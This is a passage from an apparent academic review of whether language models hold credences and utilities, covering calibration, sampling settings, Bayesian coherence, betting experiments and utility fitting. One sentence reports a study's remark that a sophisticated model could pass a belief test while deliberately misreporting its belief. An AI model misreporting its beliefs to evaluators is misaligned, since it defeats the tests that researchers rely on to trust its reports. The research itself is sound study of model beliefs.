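When only "yes" and "no" are possible, this amounts to raising each token's probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Here is what happens to a "yes" with a probability of 0.75:

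| Temperature | Calculation | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75² ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25) | 0.75 |
| 2 | √0.75 ÷ (√0.75 + √0.25) | 0.63 |

The weights are the same in every row. If the model has a credence, it presumably lies in the weights, so it can't rise from 0.63 to 0.90 because a user changed a setting. Other settings have similar effects. In top-p sampling, the program draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, "yes" passes by itself, so the model answers "yes" every time.

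Keeling and Street reply on behalf of the method that a temperature of 1 and a top-p threshold of 1 are not arbitrary settings, because together they reproduce the probabilities that the model learned. Developers typically train a model at a temperature of 1, and a top-p threshold of 1 excludes no tokens. This reply deals with the distortion, but it doesn't explain why the learned probabilities should match the model's credences.

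Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call the link between sampling frequencies and credences "sampling faithfulness" and observe that researchers usually assume it without saying so. The randomness in a sample comes from how the program draws tokens, whereas a credence concerns uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues also note that an agent scored only on whether it is right should always give the answer it thinks most likely. Someone who is 75% sure of p and always answers "yes" has a 75% chance of being right. If she instead answered "yes" at random three times in four, and "no" otherwise, her chance would fall to 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. A rational speaker could therefore give the same answer every time while being far from certain.

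*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) partly explains calibration in pre-trained models. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A model that gives its most likely answer 70% on a set of questions, but is right on only 60% of them, could predict text better by lowering the probability of every phrasing of that answer. Training should find such an easy improvement. To make it, the model must estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. It assumes, with some theoretical support, that training finds the easy ones.

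They tested the idea in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1 and grouped replies with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Nearly all the pre-trained models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, even the smallest.

So answer frequencies in these models carry information about what is true. This supplies only part of the rationale that Keeling and Street found missing, because a system can be calibrated without having credences. Matta and colleagues give the example of a program that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. The program is perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence doesn't distinguish the answers it knows from the ones it guesses. The explanation also relies on text prediction, so it applies best to the models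 that Hofweber and colleagues think have no beliefs.

### Do the measurements describe anything?

Keeling and Street defend three claims about research of this kind, one of which is that scientists who attribute credences to language models mean it literally. These scientists attribute credences about films and many other subjects, so they aren't just talking about next-token probabilities. They also want more than a useful number. Many of them hope to build honest models, and they recognise that a model could give calibrated answers by imitating a calibrated person. This possibility would hardly trouble them if they didn't think the model had its own degree of confidence to report. Researchers have continued to attribute confidence to models since then. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), for example, examines a model's confidence to investigate whether the model believes its own responses.

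They also claim that such credences are plausible but unproven. Credences might explain how a model can navigate a simulated space using text commands and then describe it, but so might learned patterns in language. Probes don't settle the question either, because the state they detect might not come in degrees, or might even be a desire that happens to correlate with the truth.

Their remaining claim is that existing methods may fail to track credences even if models have them. Researchers would then be right that models have credences but generally wrong about what they are. This claim still seems right for models that reason before they answer and for models with extensive post-training, which include most of the models people use.

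### When a model reasons first

The Minimal Assent Connection assumes that a model's next words after a question are its answer. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, and different chains can lead to different answers. The assent probability then becomes

the sum, over all possible chains, of the probability of the chain × the probability of assent after it.

Researchers can't sum the probabilities over every possible chain, so they estimate the total by sampling. Suppose 75 of 100 sampled chains end in "yes" and 25 end in "no", and the network almost always writes the answer its chain reached. The sampled frequency gives a credence of 0.75 in "yes", but the output probability of "yes" after any one chain is close to 1 or 0.

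Both figures could be correct. A person may become more confident by working through an argument, and the chain of thought adds an argument to the model's context window. *CALIBER* (2026) similarly distinguishes the confidence a model states before reasoning, when it can only estimate how likely it is to solve the problem, from the confidence it states afterwards, when it can estimate whether its particular answer is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two with 1,800 samples in each subject area and found that confidence was better calibrated after answering in nearly every setting. The improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. A researcher who reports "the model's credence" therefore has to say which point in the reply it applies to.

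More reasoning doesn't reliably improve a model's calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues expected it to break calibration, because a model often can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. On school mathematics problems, pre-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up too small a share of the samples. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for estimates of population statistics with 95% intervals and found that greater reasoning effort didn't consistently improve accuracy or calibration. Matta and colleagues, however, cut a small Llama model's calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212 by telling it to think step by step.

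Matta and colleagues also tried all three methods on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that reasons before it answers, using 1,500 hard factual questions. The last column shows how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Output probabilities | 0.700 | 0.596 |
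| Agreement across 16 samples | 0.251 | 0.825 |

The model's stated confidence and its output probabilities were nearly always close to certainty, even for several incompatible answers to the same question. Agreement among sampled answers was far more informative, but it differed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same question. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which tends to exaggerate agreement.

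By the same measure, the model was more confident on a harder question than on an easier one 31% of the time. For example, it might be more confident about where the director of *Fight Club* was born than about where David Fincher was born. Matta and colleagues attribute this either to incoherent credences or to a failure of sampling faithfulness. But a coherent model could also be more confident about the harder question if it wrongly believed that Tarantino had directed the film, and knew where Tarantino was born but not where Fincher was. The 31% figure may therefore overstate the model's incoherence.

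Outside researchers can no longer use some of these methods on certain commercial models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that output probabilities are not available for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 still returned some. Another thread, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a message that a GPT-5 model accepts only a temperature of 1, the value Keeling and Street recommend in their reply. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and top-p settings. For such models, researchers have to rely on what the model writes, in either one response or many.

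### What post-training does to the numbers

On Hofweber and colleagues' view, post-training is what can give a model beliefs, but it also changes the output probabilities that they use to define credence. Suppose a pre-trained model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.75, and "yes" is correct in 75% of such cases. Developers then reward the model for correct answers. Like the speaker who wants to be right, it does best by always answering "yes", so training pushes the probability of "yes" towards 1 even though the model has received no new evidence about p.

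Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the model Mistral 7B. The pre-trained version and a version trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer in each pair more probable, was significantly miscalibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, since learning from preferences doesn't reward accurate probabilities the way imitating examples does.

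Other results fit this explanation less well. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on a multiple-choice exam, whichever dataset their developers had used. Its own experiments involved training on examples. Matta and colleagues compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained further on human feedback. The second version had a slightly lower calibration error (0.325 instead of 0.365), but its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. They used only 200 questions per task, so the small improvement may be noise.

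If post-training raises the probability of "yes" from 0.75 to nearly 1, the Minimal Assent Connection implies that the model has become almost certain of p. But the model may be as unsure as before and only have changed how it answers questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found signs of this kind of change when training a model to state its confidence accurately. The training seemed to leave an existing internal signal in place and change how the later layers turned it into a stated number. Bets could help to tell the two explanations apart, provided that the model wants money and chooses fairly sensibly. If it has become almost certain, it should be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if p is true. If it still refuses to pay more than 75 cents, post-training has probably changed how it answers and not its credence.

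## Do language models' beliefs fit together and guide their choices?

A bet can reveal a model's credence only if the model's choices depend on its credences in a regular way. Researchers test this by comparing a model's probabilities with one another and with its decisions. They mostly use probabilities that the model writes down or that they read from its output, so when a model fails a test, the cause may be its credences or the way the researchers obtained the numbers.

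### Adding up probabilities

Some early evidence came from Betz and Richardson's small models, which had learned only from simulated writers. The models' degrees of belief became more coherent as they trained on their own texts. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, all of which had learned from ordinary text. They asked the models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a randomly chosen day in England in 2025, and told them to answer with only a number.

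The laws of probability connect the answers. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B).

Adding the chance of rain to the chance of cold counts the cold, rainy days twice. So does the right-hand side, since those days are both "rainy and cold" and "rainy or cold". If we move every term to one side, we get an identity that should equal zero, and we can build others in the same way:

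P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

A researcher can check these without knowing how often it rains in England.

None of the four models was fully coherent, and their errors followed a pattern also found in people. When an identity adds as many probabilities as it subtracts, people's answers total close to zero on average. When it adds one more than it subtracts, the total is too high, and when it adds two more, the error is about twice as large. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each model every question five times at temperature 1. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1.

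Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of how people judge probabilities. According to this theory, a person has a coherent underlying probability θ for each event but can't read it off directly. She imagines N cases and counts how many include the event. Since a small sample is unreliable, she adds 2k made-up cases, half of which include the event, and then works out the proportion. Her average answer is

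N/(N + 2k) × θ + k/(N + 2k).

With eight imagined cases and k = 1, this comes to 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every answer towards 0.5:

| Event | Underlying probability | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| B and not A | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| A or B | 0.7 | 0.66 |

The average answers satisfy the first identity exactly, because 0.50 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. For the second identity, the sum is 0.50 + 0.26 − 0.66 = 0.10 instead of 0. The same distortion affects every answer, but it cancels out when the identity has equal numbers of plus and minus terms. A researcher who used only the first identity would wrongly conclude that the answers were coherent. The theory also predicts the upside-down U, because the number of imagined cases that include the event varies most when θ is near 0.5, just as the number of heads in a few coin tosses varies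 most when the coin is fair.

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-token prediction leads to something similar, because under certain assumptions, predicting the next item in a sequence amounts to Bayesian inference about the process that produced it. This is a conjecture, and they did not look for imagined cases inside the models. A rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, predicts the same patterns. The models might also have learned the bias from the many human estimates in their training text. If the Bayesian Sampler is the right explanation, incoherent answers don't prove that a model's credences are incoherent, because the underlying probabilities are coherent and are distorted when the model produces a number.

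The larger models in each family were more coherent and less variable, but newer models still fail tests of this kind. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout about patients, withholding one fact about each. Suppose the missing fact is whether a patient smokes. A coherent model's answers should satisfy

P(ill) = P(ill if a smoker) × P(smoker) + P(ill if not) × P(not a smoker).

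If a model's estimates are a 30% chance that a patient smokes, a 40% risk of illness for smokers and a 10% risk for others, its estimate of the overall risk should be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19%. Any estimates will disagree a little, so the researchers compared the models' errors with those of a statistical program that had learned the same quantities from the true frequencies. The language models were typically much less consistent than the program, and none of them was reliably the best.

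### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem says how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A 60% credence in rain is odds of 1.5 to 1. If a barometer is four times as likely to fall before rain as before dry weather, seeing it fall raises the odds to 6 to 1, or a credence of about 86%.

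Imran and colleagues built their Bayesian Coherence Coefficient from this rule. One of their texts ends "My favourite author is", and they measure the odds that a model continues with Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They then add the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" before it and measure the odds again. The change in the log odds is the observed update. To find the expected update, they put the author first and measure how much more probable the sentence about social observers is after Austen than after Shakespeare. The coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected updates across 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories. A model that updated at random would score about 0.

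They tested pre-trained models from five families, all with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The table shows a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. The slope is how far a model's log-odds moved for each unit they were expected to move.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
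| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Across all the models, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. But a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1, and every model moved less than half as far as its own likelihoods required. The coefficient doesn't penalise this, because a correlation doesn't measure slope. A model that always moved exactly half as far as it should would score 1, yet after the barometer fell it would raise its credence in rain from 60% to only 75%. This may be why Imran and colleagues found that larger models did better, while an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Fluri and colleagues, which measured the size of the errors, found no improvement.

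It is also unclear whether these numbers are credences. They are probabilities of what the speaker in a text will say next, and the speaker's favourite author isn't a fact that the model could be right or wrong about. Even a perfect predictor of text doesn't have to obey Bayes' theorem here, because the expected and observed updates come from texts that put the sentences in different orders. People who name an author first may go on to write different things from people who start with their tastes. Imran and colleagues themselves say it is uncertain whether token probabilities reflect the states that guide a model's actions.

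Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured how far models deviate from Bayes' theorem, which they call the information processing gap. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), the method multiplies a model's own probabilities for four hypotheses by the model's own likelihoods, then compares the result with the probabilities the model gives after seeing the evidence. Chen and colleagues tried several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to follow a rule of thumb the model had learned. These rules of thumb often performed better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

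Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic pictures of the world are wrong in some respects. If a model's likelihoods are wrong, applying Bayes' theorem carries the error into its updated credence. Suppose a model has a credence of 60% in rain and says that a falling barometer is 40 times as likely before rain as before dry weather, when the true figure is 4. By Bayes' theorem, its credence should rise to 98% when the barometer falls. If it rises to 85% instead, the model is incoherent but its forecast is almost exactly right. The model's likelihood estimate needs correcting, and forcing it to follow the theorem without that correction would make its forecast worse.

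Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, got the opposite result with medical records. They showed seven models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the other measurements and asked again. They also asked for the likelihoods and used them to calculate what the second answer should have been. The average squared gap between the second answer and the calculated one was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.24 in probability, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other models. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than both the calculated answer and the model's first answer.

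The way Pal and colleagues asked their questions may explain part of this. The models had to reply with a single character, T or F, and the researchers used its output probability as the credence. Post-training can push that probability towards 0 or 1 without any new evidence. Extra measurements might push it further, which makes the squared penalty much larger when the answer is wrong. The researchers also asked for a stated probability, but the models often refused to give one for a medical question.

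Language models' beliefs fit together much better when the models reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues created fictional worlds in which a model has to identify a protein from experimental results. Since they chose the starting probabilities and the likelihoods, they knew the correct answer at every step. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' theorem. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over ten or more pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

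This is strong evidence that current models can apply Bayes' theorem, but a statistics program can apply it too. In the protein worlds, the prompt supplies every probability needed, so a model might calculate perfectly there and still do badly at revising its own beliefs about medicine or politics. Filbry and colleagues therefore also used the game Twenty Questions, where a model has to rely on its own knowledge of animals. For real forecasts, they checked for Dutch books both between separate chats and within a single chat. Coherence is easier to achieve within one chat, because the model's earlier numbers are part of its input and it can make the later ones fit.

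Models can also update their beliefs incorrectly during long interactions. If a model answers the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the context window, it learns nothing new about the world, so its probabilities shouldn't drift in any predictable direction. *From Drift to Coherence* found that they do drift at first on multiple-choice questions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to models' stated probabilities in games and to beliefs inferred from their internal activity, and found that both became less Bayesian as the games went on. Ilanyan and Jain's *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty* found that in poker, Llama 3.1 70B's estimates of an opponent's hand were closer to those implied by the cards alone than to those implied by the cards and the opponent's bets together, so it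 learned less from the bets than a good player would have.

### When a stated probability explains a decision

A model's probabilities could be perfectly coherent and still have nothing to do with its decisions. Yamin and colleagues ask what conditions a model's decisions must meet if its stated probability is the belief behind them, without assuming that they know the model's utility function. Their standard is a near-rational agent, which tends to choose options with higher expected utility but may do so with some randomness. For example, it might trade off expected utility against staying close to a default behavior, which resembles the way many developers post-train language models.

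They assume that the agent's utility can depend on what it does and on whether the patient is ill, but not on the other details in the patient's file. Like Broome's rule, this restriction answers the triviality objection by limiting the differences that an agent may care about.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a near-rational agent's belief must meet two conditions. One, called sufficiency, is that the belief contains everything the agent knows about the illness that affects its decision. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to be ill. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients, half of whom are ill, and clears the other 60, a sixth of whom are ill. Its decisions therefore contain information about the illness that the stated 30% leaves out, so that number can't be the whole belief behind them.

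The other condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability of illness rises, the model's choices must shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. With only two actions, this means that the model makes the diagnosis more often as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues also let the model decline to make a diagnosis, and how it values declining is not known in advance. They therefore count the condition as met if some set of values for the three actions makes the model's average rise at every step from the lowest stated probabilities to the highest. Suppose that a diagnosis counts as 1, clearing the patient as 0 and declining as 0.5. If the model clears 80% of low-risk patients and declines to diagnose the rest, its average for them is 0.1. If it diagnoses half of the high-risk patients, declines on 30% and clears 20%, its average for them is 0.65.

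If either condition fails, no near-rational agent with the stated belief could have produced the decisions. If both hold, then apart from a technicality, some near-rational agent with that belief would have produced exactly the same pattern. A test that uses only these stated probabilities, decisions and outcomes can't establish more without assuming something about the model's preferences. Even a model that passes might not have the belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its belief.

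The researchers tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of crying and fever in children. They asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, so that a model couldn't adjust one to fit the other. Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations of model and disease, though the failures were often small. On average, adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 15% for Llama and by 5% or 6% for the other models. The reduction was largest for heart disease, at 16%.

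The models did better on monotonicity. In 9 of the 16 combinations, their choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose. Six others were compatible with the condition but didn't clearly show it, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. The models that did well on these tests weren't necessarily the ones whose probabilities obeyed the smoker equation. A model's stated probabilities can therefore predict its decisions fairly well even when they are inconsistent with each other.

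Noise might explain part of the failure of sufficiency. A model could reach 25% in one conversation and 35% in another, and its decision in a third would then contain information that isn't in a single stated number. The model would "know more than it says" only in the sense that one sample is a poor measurement.

### Bets against stated beliefs

Pal and colleagues tested their seven models with bets and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked the models for the probabilities of future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed each model the market's probability and asked it to bet to maximise a stated utility function. One such function was the logarithm of wealth, under which a model that thinks an event is 60% likely should stake a fifth of its money on it if the market's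 probability is 50%. Most models' bets were further from the ideal than making no bets would have been.

A model might choose the side of a bet that fits its beliefs but miscalculate the stake, so Pal and colleagues also checked the side alone. No model bet in line with its measured probabilities more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet against theirs more than half the time. Yet each model mostly chose the same side under both utility functions, so its bets weren't random.

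The models' beliefs may still affect their choices, since there are several other ways to explain this. Which side of a bet is right depends on the price, so a model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet against it if the market price implies a 70% chance. A model that simply bet on the more likely outcome would seem to contradict itself. The prompt also described the market as fair, which gave the models a reason to move towards its probability before betting. This could justify a smaller bet, but hardly one in the opposite direction.

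Part of the problem may also be that models misunderstand odds. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) asked models for fair betting odds on their own answers. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1, which imply a 50% chance of being right, in 55% of cases, and in 81% when the question was shorter. Pal and colleagues checked that most of their models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, but in a coin bet the model and the market don't disagree about the probability.

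The size of a bet seems more informative when a model is betting on its own predictions. In a small pilot study, *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency. Predictions backed by at least 40,000 coins were right about 99% of the time, while those backed by very small bets were much less reliable. This is compatible with Pal and colleagues' findings, because the size of a bet can reflect how likely a prediction is to be right without matching the probability that the model would state.

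Pal and colleagues also tested a choice that involves no money by telling each model that its answer was wrong and recording whether it kept the answer. A model that acts on its beliefs should keep confident answers more often than doubtful ones. On a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means that it always does, GPT-4o scored 0.84. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when the researchers measured its confidence by repeated sampling but only 0.04 when they used output probabilities. Llama's behaviour was the same in both cases, so at least some of the apparent inconsistency depends on how researchers measure belief.

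### One hidden number, sixteen questions

If every measurement of a belief is noisy, it makes sense to combine many of them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder, treats a belief as a hidden number that no single answer reveals exactly. If a model acts as if it has beliefs, this number should predict its answers to many different questions about the same case.

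The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the model reads a patient's profile and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In another, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the others, and judges whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads the materials of a social science experiment and predicts which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

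For each case, the model answered 16 separate questions, reasoning before each answer. Three asked how likely the event was: as a number, as a choice between ranges of probability, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways. Here is one of the problems, for kidney disease:

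- **Threshold.** Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- **Error costs.** Decide whether to screen, given that missing the disease is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.
- **Bet.** Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

An agent that maximises its expected score should do the same in all three, because a gain of r points against a loss of 1 breaks even at a probability of

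1 ÷ (r + 1).

Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, and so thresholds of about 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They assume that each case has one hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that the model's stated probability equals z on average, with some noise. For each decision, they use the formula

log odds of acting = α + β × log odds of z.

The log odds of z are the logarithm of z ÷ (1 − z). The numbers α and β are the same for every case but differ between questions, and β must be positive, so the model becomes more likely to act as z rises. The model acts half the time when the log odds of z equal −α/β, which Smolin and Wilder treat as its decision threshold. β measures how sharply the model's behaviour changes around that point. The table shows how often a model with a threshold of 20% would act, for two values of β:

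| Hidden number z | Acts, if β = 1 | Acts, if β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 63% | 90% |

As β grows, the model comes closer to the textbook agent, which never acts below the threshold and always acts above it.

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from some of the cases, then made predictions for new ones. For each new case, they inferred z from the model's three probability judgements and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions. They also used the decisions to predict the probability judgements. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model gave different answers in them. Guessing would score 0.5.

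They tested nine models, from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The most capable models had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. The weaker models did much worse. In the most capable models, a single stated probability did nearly as well as all the other answers combined, so a researcher who can ask only one question loses little by asking for a probability. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or replacing the formula with a more flexible curve, did not improve the predictions.

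Smolin and Wilder also made the test harder by estimating the formula from two of the three ways of presenting a decision and predicting choices in the third, or by estimating it from two domains and predicting choices in the other. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models but got much worse for weaker ones. The accurate predictions are good evidence that the hidden number isn't just a summary of habits the researchers had already seen.

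The study also addresses the worry about noise. For the most capable models, a decision contained little information about the true outcome beyond what was in z, and violations of sufficiency averaged below 5% in relative terms. Combining many answers seems to recover much of what a single stated probability leaves out, although the two studies used different models, tasks and measures of violation.

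### Stated numbers on the wrong scale

If the capable models understood their instructions perfectly, the threshold that Smolin and Wilder estimated from the models' decisions would match the one in the prompt. The two were close for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds they plotted, and the estimate hardly changed whether the prompt gave a probability, error costs or a bet. Such effects of presentation, called framing effects, were much larger in weaker models, which often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision.

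A weaker model can therefore be predictable even when its numbers seem to contradict each other. Suppose the chatbot that said "60%" and declined the rain ticket buys such tickets whenever it would state a probability above 75%, and almost never below. By its own numbers, it should buy whenever it would state a probability above 50%. But anyone who knows its threshold is 75% can predict its choices from the probabilities it states, including its refusal at 60%. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model has degrees of belief but doesn't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Its stated probabilities and its choices would then reflect the same hidden number on different scales.

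Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that the model may instead be risk-averse. If it weighs losing 50 cents three times as heavily as gaining 50 cents, it should buy the ticket only above 75%, so its stated probabilities could be accurate. Its choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, just as choices couldn't distinguish Zynda's two descriptions of the same agent. They need some assumption to fix the scale, and they assume that stated probabilities are right on average. Their thresholds therefore can't show whether the fault lies in the model's probabilities or in its attitude to bets. Asking for the same decision in terms of error costs, without mentioning a bet, helps because a general aversion to losses should affect that version too.

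Their results fit interpretationism well. Attributing a belief to a capable model lets an observer predict its answers to questions that look quite different, and the poor results for weaker models show that this success wasn't guaranteed. But the hidden number might not be a belief. A simple calculator that worked out the risk of kidney disease from age, blood pressure and diabetes, then compared it with each threshold, would pass that disease's test perfectly. The same calculator would fail at Werewolf, so the range of problems a model can handle is some evidence that it has beliefs. A representationalist would still ask whether the model has an internal state that carries the number and produces the answers. Smolin and Wilder leave that question open, and say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs.

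Pal and colleagues used mostly older and smaller models, often took the probability of a single character as the belief, and added a market price to the decision. Smolin and Wilder let their models reason first and included newer ones. Both studies found that weaker models' bets didn't match their stated probabilities. Pal and colleagues treated each mismatch as an inconsistency, whereas Smolin and Wilder asked whether the mismatches were regular enough to predict.

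All the problems in Smolin and Wilder's main study have two possible states, and most end with a single decision. People usually rely on beliefs over a longer period, gathering evidence and acting several times. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) studied tasks in which reasoning models choose a series of experiments. A second language model read their reasoning and estimated how probable the reasoning models thought each option was. These estimated beliefs correlated well with the experiments the models chose next, but both the beliefs and the choices shifted too much in response to new results.

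## Do language models have preferences that a utility function describes?

In many of the experiments on bets and diagnoses, researchers told the model what each outcome was worth, for example that missing a case of kidney disease was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A model can follow such instructions without having any preference of its own about kidney disease. To find out whether it has its own utilities, researchers have to let it choose between outcomes without saying what they are worth, and check whether its choices are consistent with one another.

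### From choices to utilities

The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They collected 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", "Global poverty rates decline by 10%" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. They usually asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and also asked it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose which pairs to ask about, concentrating on outcomes that seemed close in value or that the model had rarely compared.

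Models often give different answers to the same question, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which predicts how often each answer will occur. It treats the utility of an outcome as a quantity that fluctuates around an average μ with a variance σ². On each occasion, the language model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

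Φ((μ of x − μ of y) ÷ √(σ² of x + σ² of y)).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. It is 50% when z is 0 and 84% when z is 1, so the language model picks x more often as x's average utility increases relative to y's.

Here is a fit with three outcomes: ten dollars, a kayak and a fall in global poverty. To keep it simple, suppose every variance is 0.5, so that the square root is always 1. The zero point is arbitrary, so we can give the ten dollars an average utility of 0. If the model picks the kayak over the money in 14 of 20 answers, the kayak's utility must be 0.52, because 70% of the bell curve lies below 0.52. If it picks the fall in poverty over the kayak in 17 of 20 answers, the gap between those two is 1.04, which puts the fall in poverty at 1.56. These numbers predict an answer that we haven't used yet:

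| Choice | Gap in average utility | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kayak over ten dollars | 0.52 | 70% (observed) |
| Fall in poverty over kayak | 1.04 | 85% (observed) |
| Fall in poverty over ten dollars | 1.56 | 94% (predicted) |

If the model picks the fall in poverty over the money in 19 of 20 answers, one set of utilities describes all its choices well, but no set does if it picks the fall in poverty in only 11 of 20. In the extreme case, the model's preferences form a cycle in which it picks the kayak over the money, the fall in poverty over the kayak, and the money over the fall in poverty, each 70% of the time. The method's best fit then gives all three the same utility and predicts 50% for every pair.

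In a real fit, a computer adjusts all the averages and variances together to match the answers, and researchers then test the result on pairs left out of the fit. This is stricter than the trivial fitting that works for any behaviour, because researchers can't redescribe the outcomes afterwards to make the utilities match. But these utilities are not yet the ones in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, because the gap of 1.04 measures how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, not what risks it would accept to get it.

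### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to 23 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were more decisive and had fewer cycles. If a model chose decisively but at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

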